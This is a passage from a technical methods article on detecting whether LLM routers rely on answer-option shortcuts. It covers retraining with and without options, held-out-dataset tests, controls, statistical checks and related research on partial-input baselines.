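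Two recent studies of text routers are relevant to this result, though neither repeats it. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a router from 128 simple text patterns, such as counts of digits, punctuation marks and short lines. In distribution, it averaged 76.43% over four benchmarks, about the same as the 76.41% of the best router based on a neural network's embeddings. The researchers had removed each dataset's prompt template, but the patterns still differed clearly between datasets. Questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, stood out for their short lines and numbers, as one would expect from lists of options. A router can therefore do well in an ordinary test using surface features like these, but the study didn't test on held-out datasets, so it doesn't show what happens when those features change.

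Torti and colleagues did hold out datasets and found the same kind of matching as in the OOD-CV heat map. When they removed a dataset from RouterBench, on average 78.4% of the 100 training queries nearest to each of its queries came from a single other dataset. That other dataset's results were rarely the best predictor of which models would do well on the removed one.

They then replaced the embeddings with the internal state of a language model that had just read the prompt. The simple method of copying from the nearest queries improved from 0.6615 to 0.7007 on their measure of correctness and cost. The new neighbours also shared the query's answer format much more often, although Torti and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the improvement. If answer format does help, deleting the options may remove useful information along with the shortcut, because the list also identifies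 the question as multiple choice. Cooper and colleagues could not have detected this loss, since every question in their study came with a list of options.

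## Testing by retraining with and without the options

A developer can test for a shortcut by training the selector once with the answer options and once without, then comparing the two versions on familiar and new datasets. Cooper and colleagues ran most of this test, and their tables contain enough data to complete it for one of their two routers. The same test works for any other part of the input that a developer can remove on its own, such as image metadata or a system prompt.

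### The procedure

The developer starts with the usual records of how every answering model did on every query, from several datasets.

1. Set aside a random part of each dataset for testing, and keep identical queries on the same side of the split. *SeLMRoute* found 58 repeats among the 11,481 queries it took from LLMRouterBench.
2. Train the selector on the remaining part of every dataset, once with the field and once without it. Everything else stays the same, including the labels, the number of training steps and the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training.
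3. Test both versions on the part set aside from each dataset. This is the in-distribution test.
4. For each dataset in turn, train both versions again without any of its examples, then test them on the same queries as in step 3. This is the held-out-dataset test.
5. Repeat everything with several seeds.

With ten datasets and five seeds, this takes 2 × 11 × 5 = 110 training runs. The answering models don't have to run again, because their answers are already recorded. They always get the full prompt, so only the selector's input changes.

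The results give three numbers:

held-out gain = accuracy without the field − accuracy with it, on held-out datasets

in-distribution gain = accuracy without the field − accuracy with it, in distribution

interaction contrast = held-out gain − in-distribution gain

In the earlier worked example, suppose that removing the options makes the router rely on the question. Its accuracy then rises from 60% to 78% on the new dataset and falls from 82.5% to 80.5% on the familiar ones, so the contrast between the two changes is 18 − (−2) = 20 points.

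The subtraction is needed because removing a field can also help for reasons unrelated to new datasets, such as making the input shorter and easier to learn from. If that effect adds the same amount to both gains, it cancels out.

Each gain can be positive or not, which makes four patterns:

| Held-out gain | In-distribution gain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Zero or negative | The field is a shortcut |
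| Positive | Positive | The field gets in the way everywhere |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | The field is useful on new datasets too, or the selector ignores it |
| Zero or negative | Positive | The field helps only on new datasets, or the result is due to chance |

Removing a field indicates a shortcut only if it improves the selector's score on held-out datasets without improving it in distribution. A positive contrast, meaning the held-out change minus the in-distribution change, is not enough. If removing a field lowers the score by five points in distribution and one point on held-out datasets, the contrast is 4, but the selector still performs better with the field, because some of the field's benefit is specific to the training datasets and the rest carries over.

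Steps 3 and 4 test on the same queries because datasets differ in difficulty. *VL-RouterBench* trains routers on eleven datasets and tests them on those and on three others. One router, RouterDC, scored 73.26 on the benchmark's ranking measure for the familiar datasets and 68.88 for the new ones. Some of that gap may arise because the new datasets are harder or because routing matters less on them.

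### Holding out a dataset or a whole domain

A developer can hold out one dataset at a time or every dataset in a domain, such as all the mathematics. SeLMRoute did both with the 15 datasets of LLMRouterBench, which it grouped into mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and emotional understanding. It compared routers that received different descriptions of the query:

| What the router received | In distribution (%) | Dataset held out (%) | Domain held out (%) |
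|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from sixteen fixed questions | 72.08 | 67.02 | 65.66 |
| The same, with extra statistics | 71.30 | 67.27 | 65.44 |
| An embedding of the query | 71.16 | 67.29 | 67.31 |
| Word frequencies | 70.87 | 66.68 | 65.62 |
| Only the name of the domain | 71.08 | 65.94 | 65.64 |

The in-distribution scores are close together, and the description that scored highest there came third on held-out datasets. On held-out domains, it scored 1.65 points lower than the embedding. A developer who chose among these inputs by in-distribution score would therefore not get the one that transfers best.

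None of the held-out scores reaches the best single model's 69.23%. The comparison slightly favors that model, because it is the best over all 15 datasets, including the one the router had not trained on. An interaction contrast compares two versions of a router, so it doesn't show that either is worth using. Both versions should also be compared with the single model that does best on the training datasets alone, as in Torti and colleagues' experiments.

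The name of a new domain doesn't help a router choose a model, so the 65.64% in the last row is probably close to what a router scores with no useful information about the query. Only the embedding did clearly better. Holding out a single dataset is therefore usually a better way to look for a shortcut. A shortcut's harm shows when the question would have led the router to the right model but the options led it elsewhere. If the whole domain is missing from training, the question may not help either, so both versions do badly and the difference between their scores shrinks. Holding out a domain better suits a developer who expects users to bring entirely new kinds of task.

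Datasets with the same list of answer options need to be held out together. Otherwise, the router will have already seen the "new" dataset's options during training. Fomin similarly merged two collections of prompts, Gandalf and Mosscap, and held them out as one because both used the same system prompts.

Even datasets from different sources can share a shortcut. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on one dataset, SQuAD, to find the answer to a question in a passage. They ranked the models by accuracy on five other datasets, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing text near words from the question. They then measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

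Rankings from three of the new datasets agreed fairly well with the shortcut ranking, at 0.75 or more. Agreement was only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions, the other two, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary test on SQuAD. Models the researchers trained on each of the new datasets learned the same kinds of shortcut, and two of these models relied on them about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD. A shortcut that also works on the held-out dataset raises the score there instead of lowering it.

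So a contrast near zero does not rule out the shortcut. In routing, the test could miss it if a held-out dataset and a training dataset both have yes-or-no answers and the same model happens to be best on both. Before training anything, the developer can check for this by finding, for each dataset, the training dataset with the most similar options and seeing whether the same model is best on both. If it nearly always is, the test can't detect the shortcut, and the collection needs datasets with similar options but different best models.

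Holding out each dataset in turn is safer than picking only one or two, because the result can depend heavily on the dataset and the router. *LLM Router* (2026) removed the very hard Humanity's Last Exam dataset from the training data of six routers. Their accuracy was 6.37 to 26.20 points lower than that of reference versions trained with it.

### Choosing checkpoints without the held-out data

During training, developers usually save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on validation data. In a held-out-dataset test, the validation data must not come from the held-out dataset. Otherwise the test no longer measures how the router performs on a new dataset, because the developer has used that dataset's answers to choose the checkpoint.

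*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much this matters for image classifiers by comparing three ways of choosing among twenty training configurations. One of its datasets, Colored MNIST, contains pictures of digits whose colour is linked to the label differently in each domain. The table gives average accuracy on new domains for standard training and for invariant risk minimization, a method meant to ignore cues that change between domains.

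| Data used to choose the configuration | Standard training (%) | Invariant risk minimization (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain, held out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The special method seems to be 11.7 points better than standard training when selection uses examples from the test domain, but it is no better when selection uses new examples from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider selection on the test domain a valid way to compare methods and report it only as a reference. For those results, they limited each method to twenty evaluations on the test domain and always used the final checkpoint.

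The two legitimate ways to select a checkpoint suit different questions. Selecting on validation data from the training datasets favours checkpoints that use a shortcut, because the shortcut works on that data. Most developers select this way, so it is the right way to test whether ordinary training produces a shortcut. Holding out each training dataset in turn favours checkpoints that transfer. If the contrast is still positive with this method, more careful selection has not solved the problem.

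Torti and colleagues used the second rule for most of their routers. They set aside one of RouterBench's seven datasets for the final test and validated on each of the other six in turn. This multiplies the number of training runs, so for their neural network they validated on only two datasets, chosen in advance. The valid rule that needs the least computation is to decide the number of training steps beforehand and use the last checkpoint for both versions.

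### Seeds, averages and the number of datasets

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed give slightly different routers. In SeLMRoute's in-distribution results, the standard deviation over five random splits ranged from 0.18 to 1.03 points, depending on the input. Suppose it is 0.7 points for a single score. The interaction contrast combines four scores, so if their errors are independent, its standard deviation is 0.7 × √4 = 1.4 points. A contrast of one or two points from single runs could therefore easily be noise. Averaging over five seeds reduces the contrast's standard deviation to about 0.6 points.

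Using the same splits, seeds and recorded answers for both versions usually reduces the noise further, because both then share some of the random variation. Reusing recorded answers helps because 5.37% of Lee's results changed when the models were run again. Seeds should also cover every random choice, as in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, which they repeated three times with new data splits, starting weights and configurations, training 45,900 networks in all.

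*Beyond the Fold* (2026), a study of facial-expression datasets, recommends holding out whole datasets, partly because the result then doesn't depend on a random test split. In the procedure above, the result still depends somewhat on the split, because the held-out test covers only the part of each dataset set aside in step 1. Dividing each dataset into five parts and testing on each in turn removes most of this dependence but requires more training runs.

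The developer also has to decide how to average the results over datasets. Weighting every dataset equally estimates how well the router will do on a new dataset of the same kind. Weighting by dataset size estimates how well it will do on a new query, if future queries arrive in the same proportions. They rarely will, because the size of a public dataset mostly reflects how much data somebody chose to collect. The equal average therefore seems the better default for this test, with the size-weighted average reported next to it.

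Results for individual datasets are still needed alongside either average. Fomin's classifiers lost 8.4 points of AUC overall when tested on datasets held out of training, but on the six datasets with official test sets, the loss in accuracy ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points. Datasets that were easy under either test lowered the overall loss.

The sample size for a statistical test depends on the question. Torti and colleagues calculated margins of error by resampling queries within each held-out dataset. They state that these margins don't cover the randomness of training or the uncertainty about new datasets. With tens of thousands of queries, such margins are narrow even if the collection has only six or seven datasets. In a test of whether removing the options will help on a new dataset, each dataset counts as one observation.

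The sign test is a simple test at that level. It ignores datasets that do not change, counts how many of the others improve, and computes the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided in either direction. This probability is 0.06 if five out of five datasets improve and 0.03 if six out of six improve. With fewer than six datasets, the test therefore cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the gains are. Datasets that come in closely related pairs provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated datasets.

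### Controls

A router can reach a respectable score without using its input, which would make a comparison with and without the options meaningless. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained three routers to choose among four sizes of Google's Gemma 4. The right choice was the cheapest model that gave a fully satisfactory answer, which was the smallest model for 79.3% of the queries. The routers chose correctly between 79.27% and 79.40% of the time, and almost always picked the smallest model.

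Garg and Sagtani then ran two controls. In the random-feature control, they replaced each query's description with random numbers. In the shuffled-label control, they kept the descriptions but assigned the training labels to the wrong queries. Both controls scored 79.30%. The real routers had therefore learned little more than which label was most common.

To check whether the task was learnable, Garg and Sagtani trained another router that gave rare labels more weight. Its overall accuracy was only 41.6%, but it did choose all four models. It sent each model between 9.3% and 54.8% of the queries for which that model was right. They conclude that the task is learnable, which seems optimistic, because the four figures average 31% and guessing at random among four models would give 25%.

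Their routers' accuracy in choosing the right model also fell, from 78.7% to 39.2%, on MedQA, a set of medical questions that was not in the training data. The drop comes from a change in how often each model is right, though a shortcut failing on a new dataset would look similar. A router that always picked the smallest model would have fallen about as far, because that model was the right choice for only about 39% of the MedQA questions that any of the four models could answer.

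Removing the options from a router like this would change nothing in either test, so the contrast would be zero and a developer might wrongly conclude that the options were harmless. Before interpreting a small contrast, the developer should therefore check that the router with all its fields clearly beats both controls.

Shuffling the labels only within each dataset makes the control more specific. A router trained on these labels can still learn which model is usually best on each dataset, but nothing about individual queries. If the real router does no better than this one in distribution, it has probably learned little beyond recognising datasets.

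A variant of the random-feature control can separate a shortcut from the effect of a long input. The contrast alone can't fully separate them, because a long list may do more harm on unfamiliar datasets. The developer trains a third version of the selector, which sees each query with the options of another query, drawn at random from the whole collection. The answering model still gets the real options. The swapped lists are about as long as the real ones on average but contain no information about the query's dataset. If this version does as well on held-out datasets as the version without options, the harm came from information in the real lists. If it does as badly as the version with the real options, the likely cause is the length of the list or its position in the prompt.

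### Applying the test to the 2024 results

Cooper and colleagues report held-out results for GPT-2 and LLaMA, but in-distribution results only for GPT-2, so LLaMA has no interaction contrast. For GPT-2, the equal averages give the following, with the size-weighted figures in brackets:

| GPT-2 router | Held-out gain | In-distribution gain | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| With image metadata | 3.5 (7.6) | −0.8 (0.2) | 4.3 (7.4) |
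| Without image metadata | 0.8 (4.0) | 0.7 (0.4) | 0.1 (3.6) |

With metadata, removing the options helped on held-out datasets and slightly hurt performance in distribution, which is the shortcut pattern, when datasets are averaged equally. Without metadata, removing them helped by about the same small amount on held-out datasets and in distribution, as expected if the options were only a distraction. The weighted contrasts are positive with and without metadata, mainly because Abstract Scenes VQA is the largest dataset, with about a third of the test images.

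The effect of removing the options was uneven across the held-out datasets. Gains are in percentage points, and a positive number means the router did better without the options.

| Held-out dataset | GPT-2, metadata | GPT-2, no metadata | LLaMA, metadata | LLaMA, no metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 12.0 | 7.3 |
| OOD-CV | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.7 | 5.6 |
| Weather | −1.1 | −12.5 | 13.6 | 12.5 |
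| Skin Cancer | 0.0 | −1.3 | −6.6 | −10.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ScienceQA | 5.3 | 4.4 | −6.3 | 0.0 |
| Visual Genome Attribution | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Visual Genome Relation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Abstract Scenes VQA | 26.2 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 22.0 |
| Binary Abstract Scenes | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.7 | −1.4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Average without Abstract Scenes VQA | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

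For GPT-2 with metadata, the gain averaged only 1.0 point on the nine datasets other than Abstract Scenes VQA. Five datasets improved, one got worse and four did not change. If gains and losses were equally likely, the six datasets that changed would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that removing the options would help on another dataset.

The same count gives somewhat stronger evidence for the interaction contrast, but only with metadata. With metadata, the contrast was positive for seven datasets, negative for one and zero for two. Leaving out the zeros, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time if positive and negative results were equally likely. Without metadata, it was positive for five datasets and negative for four, which is no evidence of a consistent direction.

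Leaving out Abstract Scenes VQA shows how much the average depends on it, but doesn't make the new average the correct one, because the dataset may be the kind of case where a shortcut does harm. For GPT-2 without metadata, one could just as well leave out Weather, which lost 12.5 points on probably only 88 test cases. The average gain would then be 2.3 points instead of 0.8.

Only CIFAR-100, Abstract Scenes VQA and Hateful Memes improved in all four comparisons, and the gains on Hateful Memes were tiny. Without CIFAR-100 and Abstract Scenes VQA, the four average gains lie between −1.1 and 0.7 points. For each of these two, another dataset has the same question wordings but different options: OOD-CV for CIFAR-100, and Binary Abstract Scenes for Abstract Scenes VQA. A router that relied on the question could find the matching dataset, but one that relied on the options might not.

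The two Visual Genome datasets are also partners, but their options follow a similar pattern, so the options and the question should lead a router to the same choice. Removing the options changed each of those results by less than two points. All this fits the shortcut explanation. OOD-CV and Binary Abstract Scenes fit less well, because their partners also have different options, yet GPT-2's results on them hardly changed and LLaMA's both rose and fell. On OOD-CV, GPT-2 chose well enough with or without the options. The pattern was noticed only after the results were in, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

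The in-distribution figures are also less precise than they look. Without metadata, GPT-2's scores on eight of the ten datasets are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 test cases per dataset, although Cooper and colleagues do not say so. The two Skin Cancer scores, 36.8% and 42.1%, match 7 and 8 right answers out of 19. If so, a single case produced the 5.3-point gain on Skin Cancer, which accounts for most of the average gain of 0.7 points. The contrast of 0.1 should therefore not count as evidence that the options were harmless.

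We also cannot tell how much the results would vary between training runs, because Cooper and colleagues report no repeated seeds. They trained GPT-2 on at most 5,000 examples, so the results may have depended on which examples it saw, especially for the small datasets. If they chose checkpoints using the held-out dataset, this probably favoured whichever version's scores fluctuated more during training.

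Running more seeds would settle some of this, but the small number of datasets is the bigger limitation. For GPT-2 with metadata, the held-out gains have a standard deviation of 8.2 points across datasets. If gains vary that much in general, a developer would need roughly 45 datasets for an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 3.5 points at the 5% significance level. A more practical design would use fewer datasets, chosen in pairs with the same kind of question but different options, because the shortcut explanation predicts the largest gains for such pairs.

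## Testing what the options reveal on their own

Two tests check whether the answer options contain enough information for a shortcut, using models that receive only the options. They take less work than retraining a selector with and without the options, which requires many training runs and a good number of datasets, so they are worth running first.

### Naming the dataset and picking the model

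A dataset classifier receives only a query's answer options and predicts which dataset the query came from. An options-only selector receives the same input and predicts which answering model to use. The developer trains this selector on the same labels as the full selector and scores it using the same recorded results.

The simplest baseline for the dataset classifier is always to guess the largest dataset. With equal numbers of queries from ten datasets, this is right 10% of the time. A more informative baseline is a classifier that receives only the number and length of the options, as one of Tariq and Guinan's routers did. If it does nearly as well as the classifier with the full text, hiding the wording from a selector won't hide the dataset.

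The main baseline for the options-only selector is the best single model. A useful second comparison is a rule that uses the dataset's name to pick the model that did best on that dataset in training. An options-only selector that matches this rule has probably learned to recognise datasets and little else. If it beats the rule, the options also contain information about individual queries. For example, long decimal numbers might indicate a harder calculation.

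In the earlier worked example, the dataset classifier would score 100% on datasets A and B. The options-only selector would act like the options rule, which beat either single model on those datasets but did worse than a coin toss on the new one.

The two tests can give different results. If the same model is best on every dataset, the classifier may score 100% while the selector gains nothing, because knowing the dataset doesn't help it choose. The selector can also do well when the classifier does badly. Suppose ten mathematics datasets all have numbers as options and ten law datasets all have sentences. The classifier can't tell the mathematics datasets apart, so it names the right one only 10% of the time, but the selector can still send every mathematics query to the best model for mathematics. The same choice would probably work on a new mathematics dataset too.

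The options-only selector therefore needs testing on held-out datasets as well as on in-distribution data. None of the dataset classifier's labels is correct for a held-out dataset, but its most frequent guess is a prediction of which familiar dataset a router would match the held-out one to.

| Dataset classifier | Options-only selector, in distribution | Options-only selector, held-out datasets | Likely explanation |
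|---|---|---|---|
| Near its baseline | No better than the best single model | No better than the best single model | These models found no cue in the options |
| High | No better than the best single model | No better than the best single model | The options identify the dataset, but this doesn't help in choosing a model |
| High | Better than the best single model | No better, or worse | A shortcut is available |
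| High or low | Better than the best single model | Better than the best single model | The options contain information that transfers, such as the kind of task |

Dividing the options-only selector's gain by the full selector's gain does not give the share of routing that depends on the options. In the worked example, a selector that sees only the options gains 10 points over the best single model, one that sees only the question gains 8, and one that sees both gains 10. The shares would be 100% for the options and 80% for the question. They add up to more than 100% because the question and the options contain much of the same information, so neither share shows which of them the full selector uses.

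### Keeping the same options out of training and test data

After a random split, the same option text often appears in both training and test data, so a model can succeed by memorising it. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Mantha (2026) measured how often correct answers repeat in MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Of 134,416 training questions, 64.5% had a correct answer that was also the correct answer to another question. A baseline that ignored the question and picked the option that had most often been correct in training scored 28.1% on the test questions, compared with 25.0% for guessing.

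In a stricter split, no option string appears in both the training and test data. To catch repeats that differ only in case or punctuation, the developer first converts all options to lower case and replaces punctuation with spaces, as Mantha did to match answers. The developer then groups queries that share any option and puts each group entirely in either the training or the test data.

If common options such as "yes" or "none of these" link most of a collection into a single group, the developer can split the queries at random and delete from the training data every query that shares an option with a test query. This leaves a smaller and slightly unusual training set, so a fair comparison is with a model trained on the same number of queries from the random split, before any deletions.

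If accuracy holds up under the strict split, the model is using patterns in the options, such as their length, style or subject; if it falls to the baseline, the model was relying on the particular strings. *Auditing Failure Attribution*, a 2026 paper on models that diagnose the errors of AI agents, describes similar tests for cues in people's writing, using examples from annotators who wrote none of the training data.

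The strict split is impossible within a dataset that has one fixed list of options, as six of Cooper and colleagues' ten datasets do. An options-only model needs only a lookup table for these datasets, and the developer's only alternative is to hold out each dataset whole. Even then, some option strings may recur across datasets, as "train" does in CIFAR-100 and OOD-CV.

### From language inference to multiple choice

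Tests of this kind became common in research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers that received only the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, these classifiers clearly beat the baseline of always giving the most common label, even though the task should be impossible without the premise.

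The cause was often how people had written the examples. In some datasets, words such as "no", "sleeping" and "cat" appeared more often in hypotheses that contradicted the premise. Poliak and colleagues recommended comparing every new inference model with a version that receives only hypotheses. Researchers soon applied the idea to other tasks, and such models are generally called partial-input baselines.

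In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone. They trained it on the benchmark's own training set if there was one, and otherwise on a random half of the test set.

| Benchmark | Options per question | Guessing (%) | Options-only model (%) |
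|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU | 4 | 25 | 39 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25 | 93 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10 | 34 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 41 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10 | 51 |

Some of the cues are easy to see. In one biology question from MMLU-Pro, the correct option is far longer than the other nine. In a chemistry question, nine options have the unit J/K and the correct one is 0 with no unit. Options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten, and relative to guessing, the options-only model does much better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

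A random half-and-half split can put the same option text on both sides, so memorised strings may account for part of some scores. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) reports a result that such memorisation can't explain, because it used a rule with no training on questions. For each question, the rule retrieved Wikipedia passages related to the options and picked the option that matched the most passages. It scored up to 9.0% above random guessing across university and school science questions.

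Options that give away the answer, as in these experiments, can also affect a router indirectly. If one answering model uses such cues better than another, it gets more questions right on the datasets that contain them. The router's training data includes those extra correct answers, so the router learns to choose that model more often for similar queries, including those without the cues.

### How models answer without the question

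Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, a language model can write out its reasoning for choosing an option, although that reasoning may not accurately describe how it chose. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve models on 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without reasoning first.

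All twelve models scored well above chance when given only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%. Reasoning improved options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 or 27 when the models also had the question (the paper gives both figures). GPT-5 Mini's options-only accuracy rose only slightly when it was made to reason for longer.

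Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the options-only reasoning traces on ARC, from three models. In some, the model relied on a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, looked for a pattern among them or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

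This is good but not conclusive evidence that an options-only model can succeed by working out what the question probably was. A model that had memorised the question in training would also guess it and answer correctly. None of the guesses matched the original question word for word, but the researchers couldn't rule out memorisation. The models' written reasoning passed three checks of whether it reflected their choices, and the researchers treat it as "soft evidence".

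Newer models can reconstruct a fair number of questions from the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed twelve models the options from 2,576 medical questions and asked them to write the question. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded on 26.8% and the weakest on 9.3%. Here too, it is hard to tell whether a model recalled the question or inferred it from the options.

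Nananukul and Kejriwal left out a fourth benchmark, PubMedQA, because its options are always "yes", "no" and "maybe", so they contain no information about the individual question. But those options could still make the dataset easy for a selector to identify.

A selector given only the answer options may infer the kind of question from them, in which case its choice should also work on new datasets of that kind. It may instead make the same choice because it has memorised one dataset's list of options, which won't help on new datasets. A good in-distribution score is therefore not enough to show that the options are a shortcut.

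### A cue that is available may go unused

After 2018, many researchers took a strong partial-input baseline as a sign that ordinary models trained on the same data relied on the same cues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) disputed this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They compared training a model to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. A person who can't see the relevant context has to cheat, but someone who sees everything may still learn to do the task properly.

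Researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on SNLI, a large inference dataset. It scored 70% without the premise and 91% with it. They then took examples that were easy to solve with simple cues and rewrote the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and get these wrong. They made 300 such examples from SNLI and 300 from a related dataset, covering eight kinds of label change. RoBERTa scored at least 75% on seven of the eight and 42% on the other.

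The "but they don't" in the title is too strong. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the edited SNLI examples, well below its usual 91%. The edited examples may be harder, but the model probably also relied on the hypothesis alone some of the time.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, studied ten datasets and found that even where a model can score well from part of the input, whether models trained on the full input ignore the rest depends on the dataset. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of another example and counted how often a trained model changed its prediction, as it should. On MNLI, an inference dataset, the best hypothesis-only model scored 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label, and full-input models changed their predictions in only 47% to 82% of cases.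 Partial-input models did very well on SQuAD 2.0, a reading dataset, too, but full-input models changed their predictions at least 97% of the time.

Likewise, an options-only selector that beats the best single model shows that a router could choose well on familiar datasets by using the options, but not that the full router does so. Testing whether it does requires retraining the router without the options or changing the trained router's input.

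Routers may be more likely to ignore the question than RoBERTa was to ignore the premise. On SNLI, using the premise added 21 points, so training strongly rewarded a model for using it. On LLMRouterBench, even the best router scored slightly below a rule based only on the dataset. If a router's options already reveal the dataset, using the question would improve its score much less.

### Cues that an options-only test misses

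Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a partial-input model can fail even when the data contain a trivial cue. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis in each SNLI example. Each pair of code words indicated a label, but each single word was equally common with all three labels. A model given both sentences could score 100% by reading the code, while a model given only one could learn nothing from it.

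SNLI, a real dataset, also contained cues of this kind. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on it. When Feng and colleagues also gave the model the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. A single noun such as "camera" is rarely enough for a person to judge whether a hypothesis is true, so the model was probably using regularities in how people had written the examples.

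For a router, the equivalent is a combination of fields that identifies the dataset when neither field does so alone. Suppose a developer trains a router on equal numbers of queries from four datasets:

| Dataset | Options | Question begins | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes, no | "Is it true that" | Model 1 |
| Q | Yes, no | "Does the passage" | Model 2 |
| R | True, false | "Is it true that" | Model 2 |
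| S | True, false | "Does the passage" | Model 1 |

If the better model's advantage is the same on every dataset, an options-only selector does no better than always picking one model, because model 1 is the better choice half the time for each list of options. A selector that sees only the opening words fails for the same reason. The full router can combine the options with the opening words to pick the better model for each dataset, without reading the rest of the question. The dataset classifier would give some warning, because the options narrow four datasets to two and raise its accuracy from 25% to 50%.

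Developers should therefore also test the options together with other fields that might identify a dataset, such as image metadata or a question's opening words. This could matter for Cooper and colleagues' GPT-2 router, whose equally weighted results fit the shortcut pattern only when it had image metadata. The router may have combined the metadata with the options, but the difference could also be chance.

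A test can also miss cues in the options because the options-only model is too weak. Chandak and colleagues repeated their experiment with DeBERTa, a smaller and older language model than Qwen3-4B. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag, but it learned nothing on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which have ten options per question. A developer who had tried only DeBERTa might have concluded that MMLU-Pro's options contained no cues, even though Qwen3-4B scored 41% from the options alone.

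Prompting a model without training it can also miss cues. With a prompt alone, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that its makers selected to reduce such problems, and models that are only prompted with the options do worse on it than on HellaSwag. But after fine-tuning, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. An options-only score is therefore a lower bound on what the options reveal.

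An options-only selector should be at least as capable as the selector under test, and the simplest choice is the same architecture with the same amount of training. The developer can also check the dataset classifier by adding a different made-up word to the options of each dataset and training it again. If it still can't identify the datasets, its failure on the real options is very weak evidence that those options don't reveal which dataset they came from.

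### How far the options sway an answer

Some measures apply to a model that receives both the question and the options. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, split a model's preference into a part due to the options and a part due to the question. Let S(x) be the model's score for option x, usually the logarithm of its probability, and let C(x) be the score when the question is blank. For the two options with the highest scores, x1 and x2:

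lead due to the options = C(x1) − C(x2)

lead due to the question = [S(x1) − C(x1)] − [S(x2) − C(x2)]

The two parts add up to the lead, S(x1) − S(x2). If the part due to the options is larger, the decision counts as choice-sensitive. For example, if x1 leads by 2.0 with the question and by 1.5 without it, the options contribute 1.5 and the question contributes 0.5, so the decision is choice-sensitive.

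Cho and colleagues tested models from three families on HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU. When the prompt listed the options, roughly 20% to 40% of decisions were choice-sensitive. When the models instead scored each option separately as a continuation of the question, the share was 50% to 60%. Larger models were usually less sensitive, especially without a list.

A choice-sensitive decision can still be correct. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MMLU with lettered options, 23.6% of decisions were choice-sensitive. About 60% of those were correct, compared with 70% of the rest.

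The way of scoring can matter more than the model's understanding. When Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong ending in each HellaSwag question with "Hello, everyone.", Llama 3.1 gave this the highest probability 93% of the time if it scored each ending separately. The greeting is a common phrase, so its probability is high regardless of the question. They propose a different score that measures how much the question raises an option's probability, relative to the largest possible increase:

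adjusted score = [log P(x with question) − log P(x without question)] / [−log P(x without question)]

With this score the greeting won less than 0.2% of the time. But the correction can also reject a good answer. Suppose the question raises option A's probability from 0.10 to 0.30 and option B's from 0.60 to 0.65. A's adjusted score is 0.48 and B's is 0.16, so A wins even though the model gives B more than twice the probability. If B was a sensible guess from the options alone and the question confirmed it, the adjusted score picks the wrong answer.

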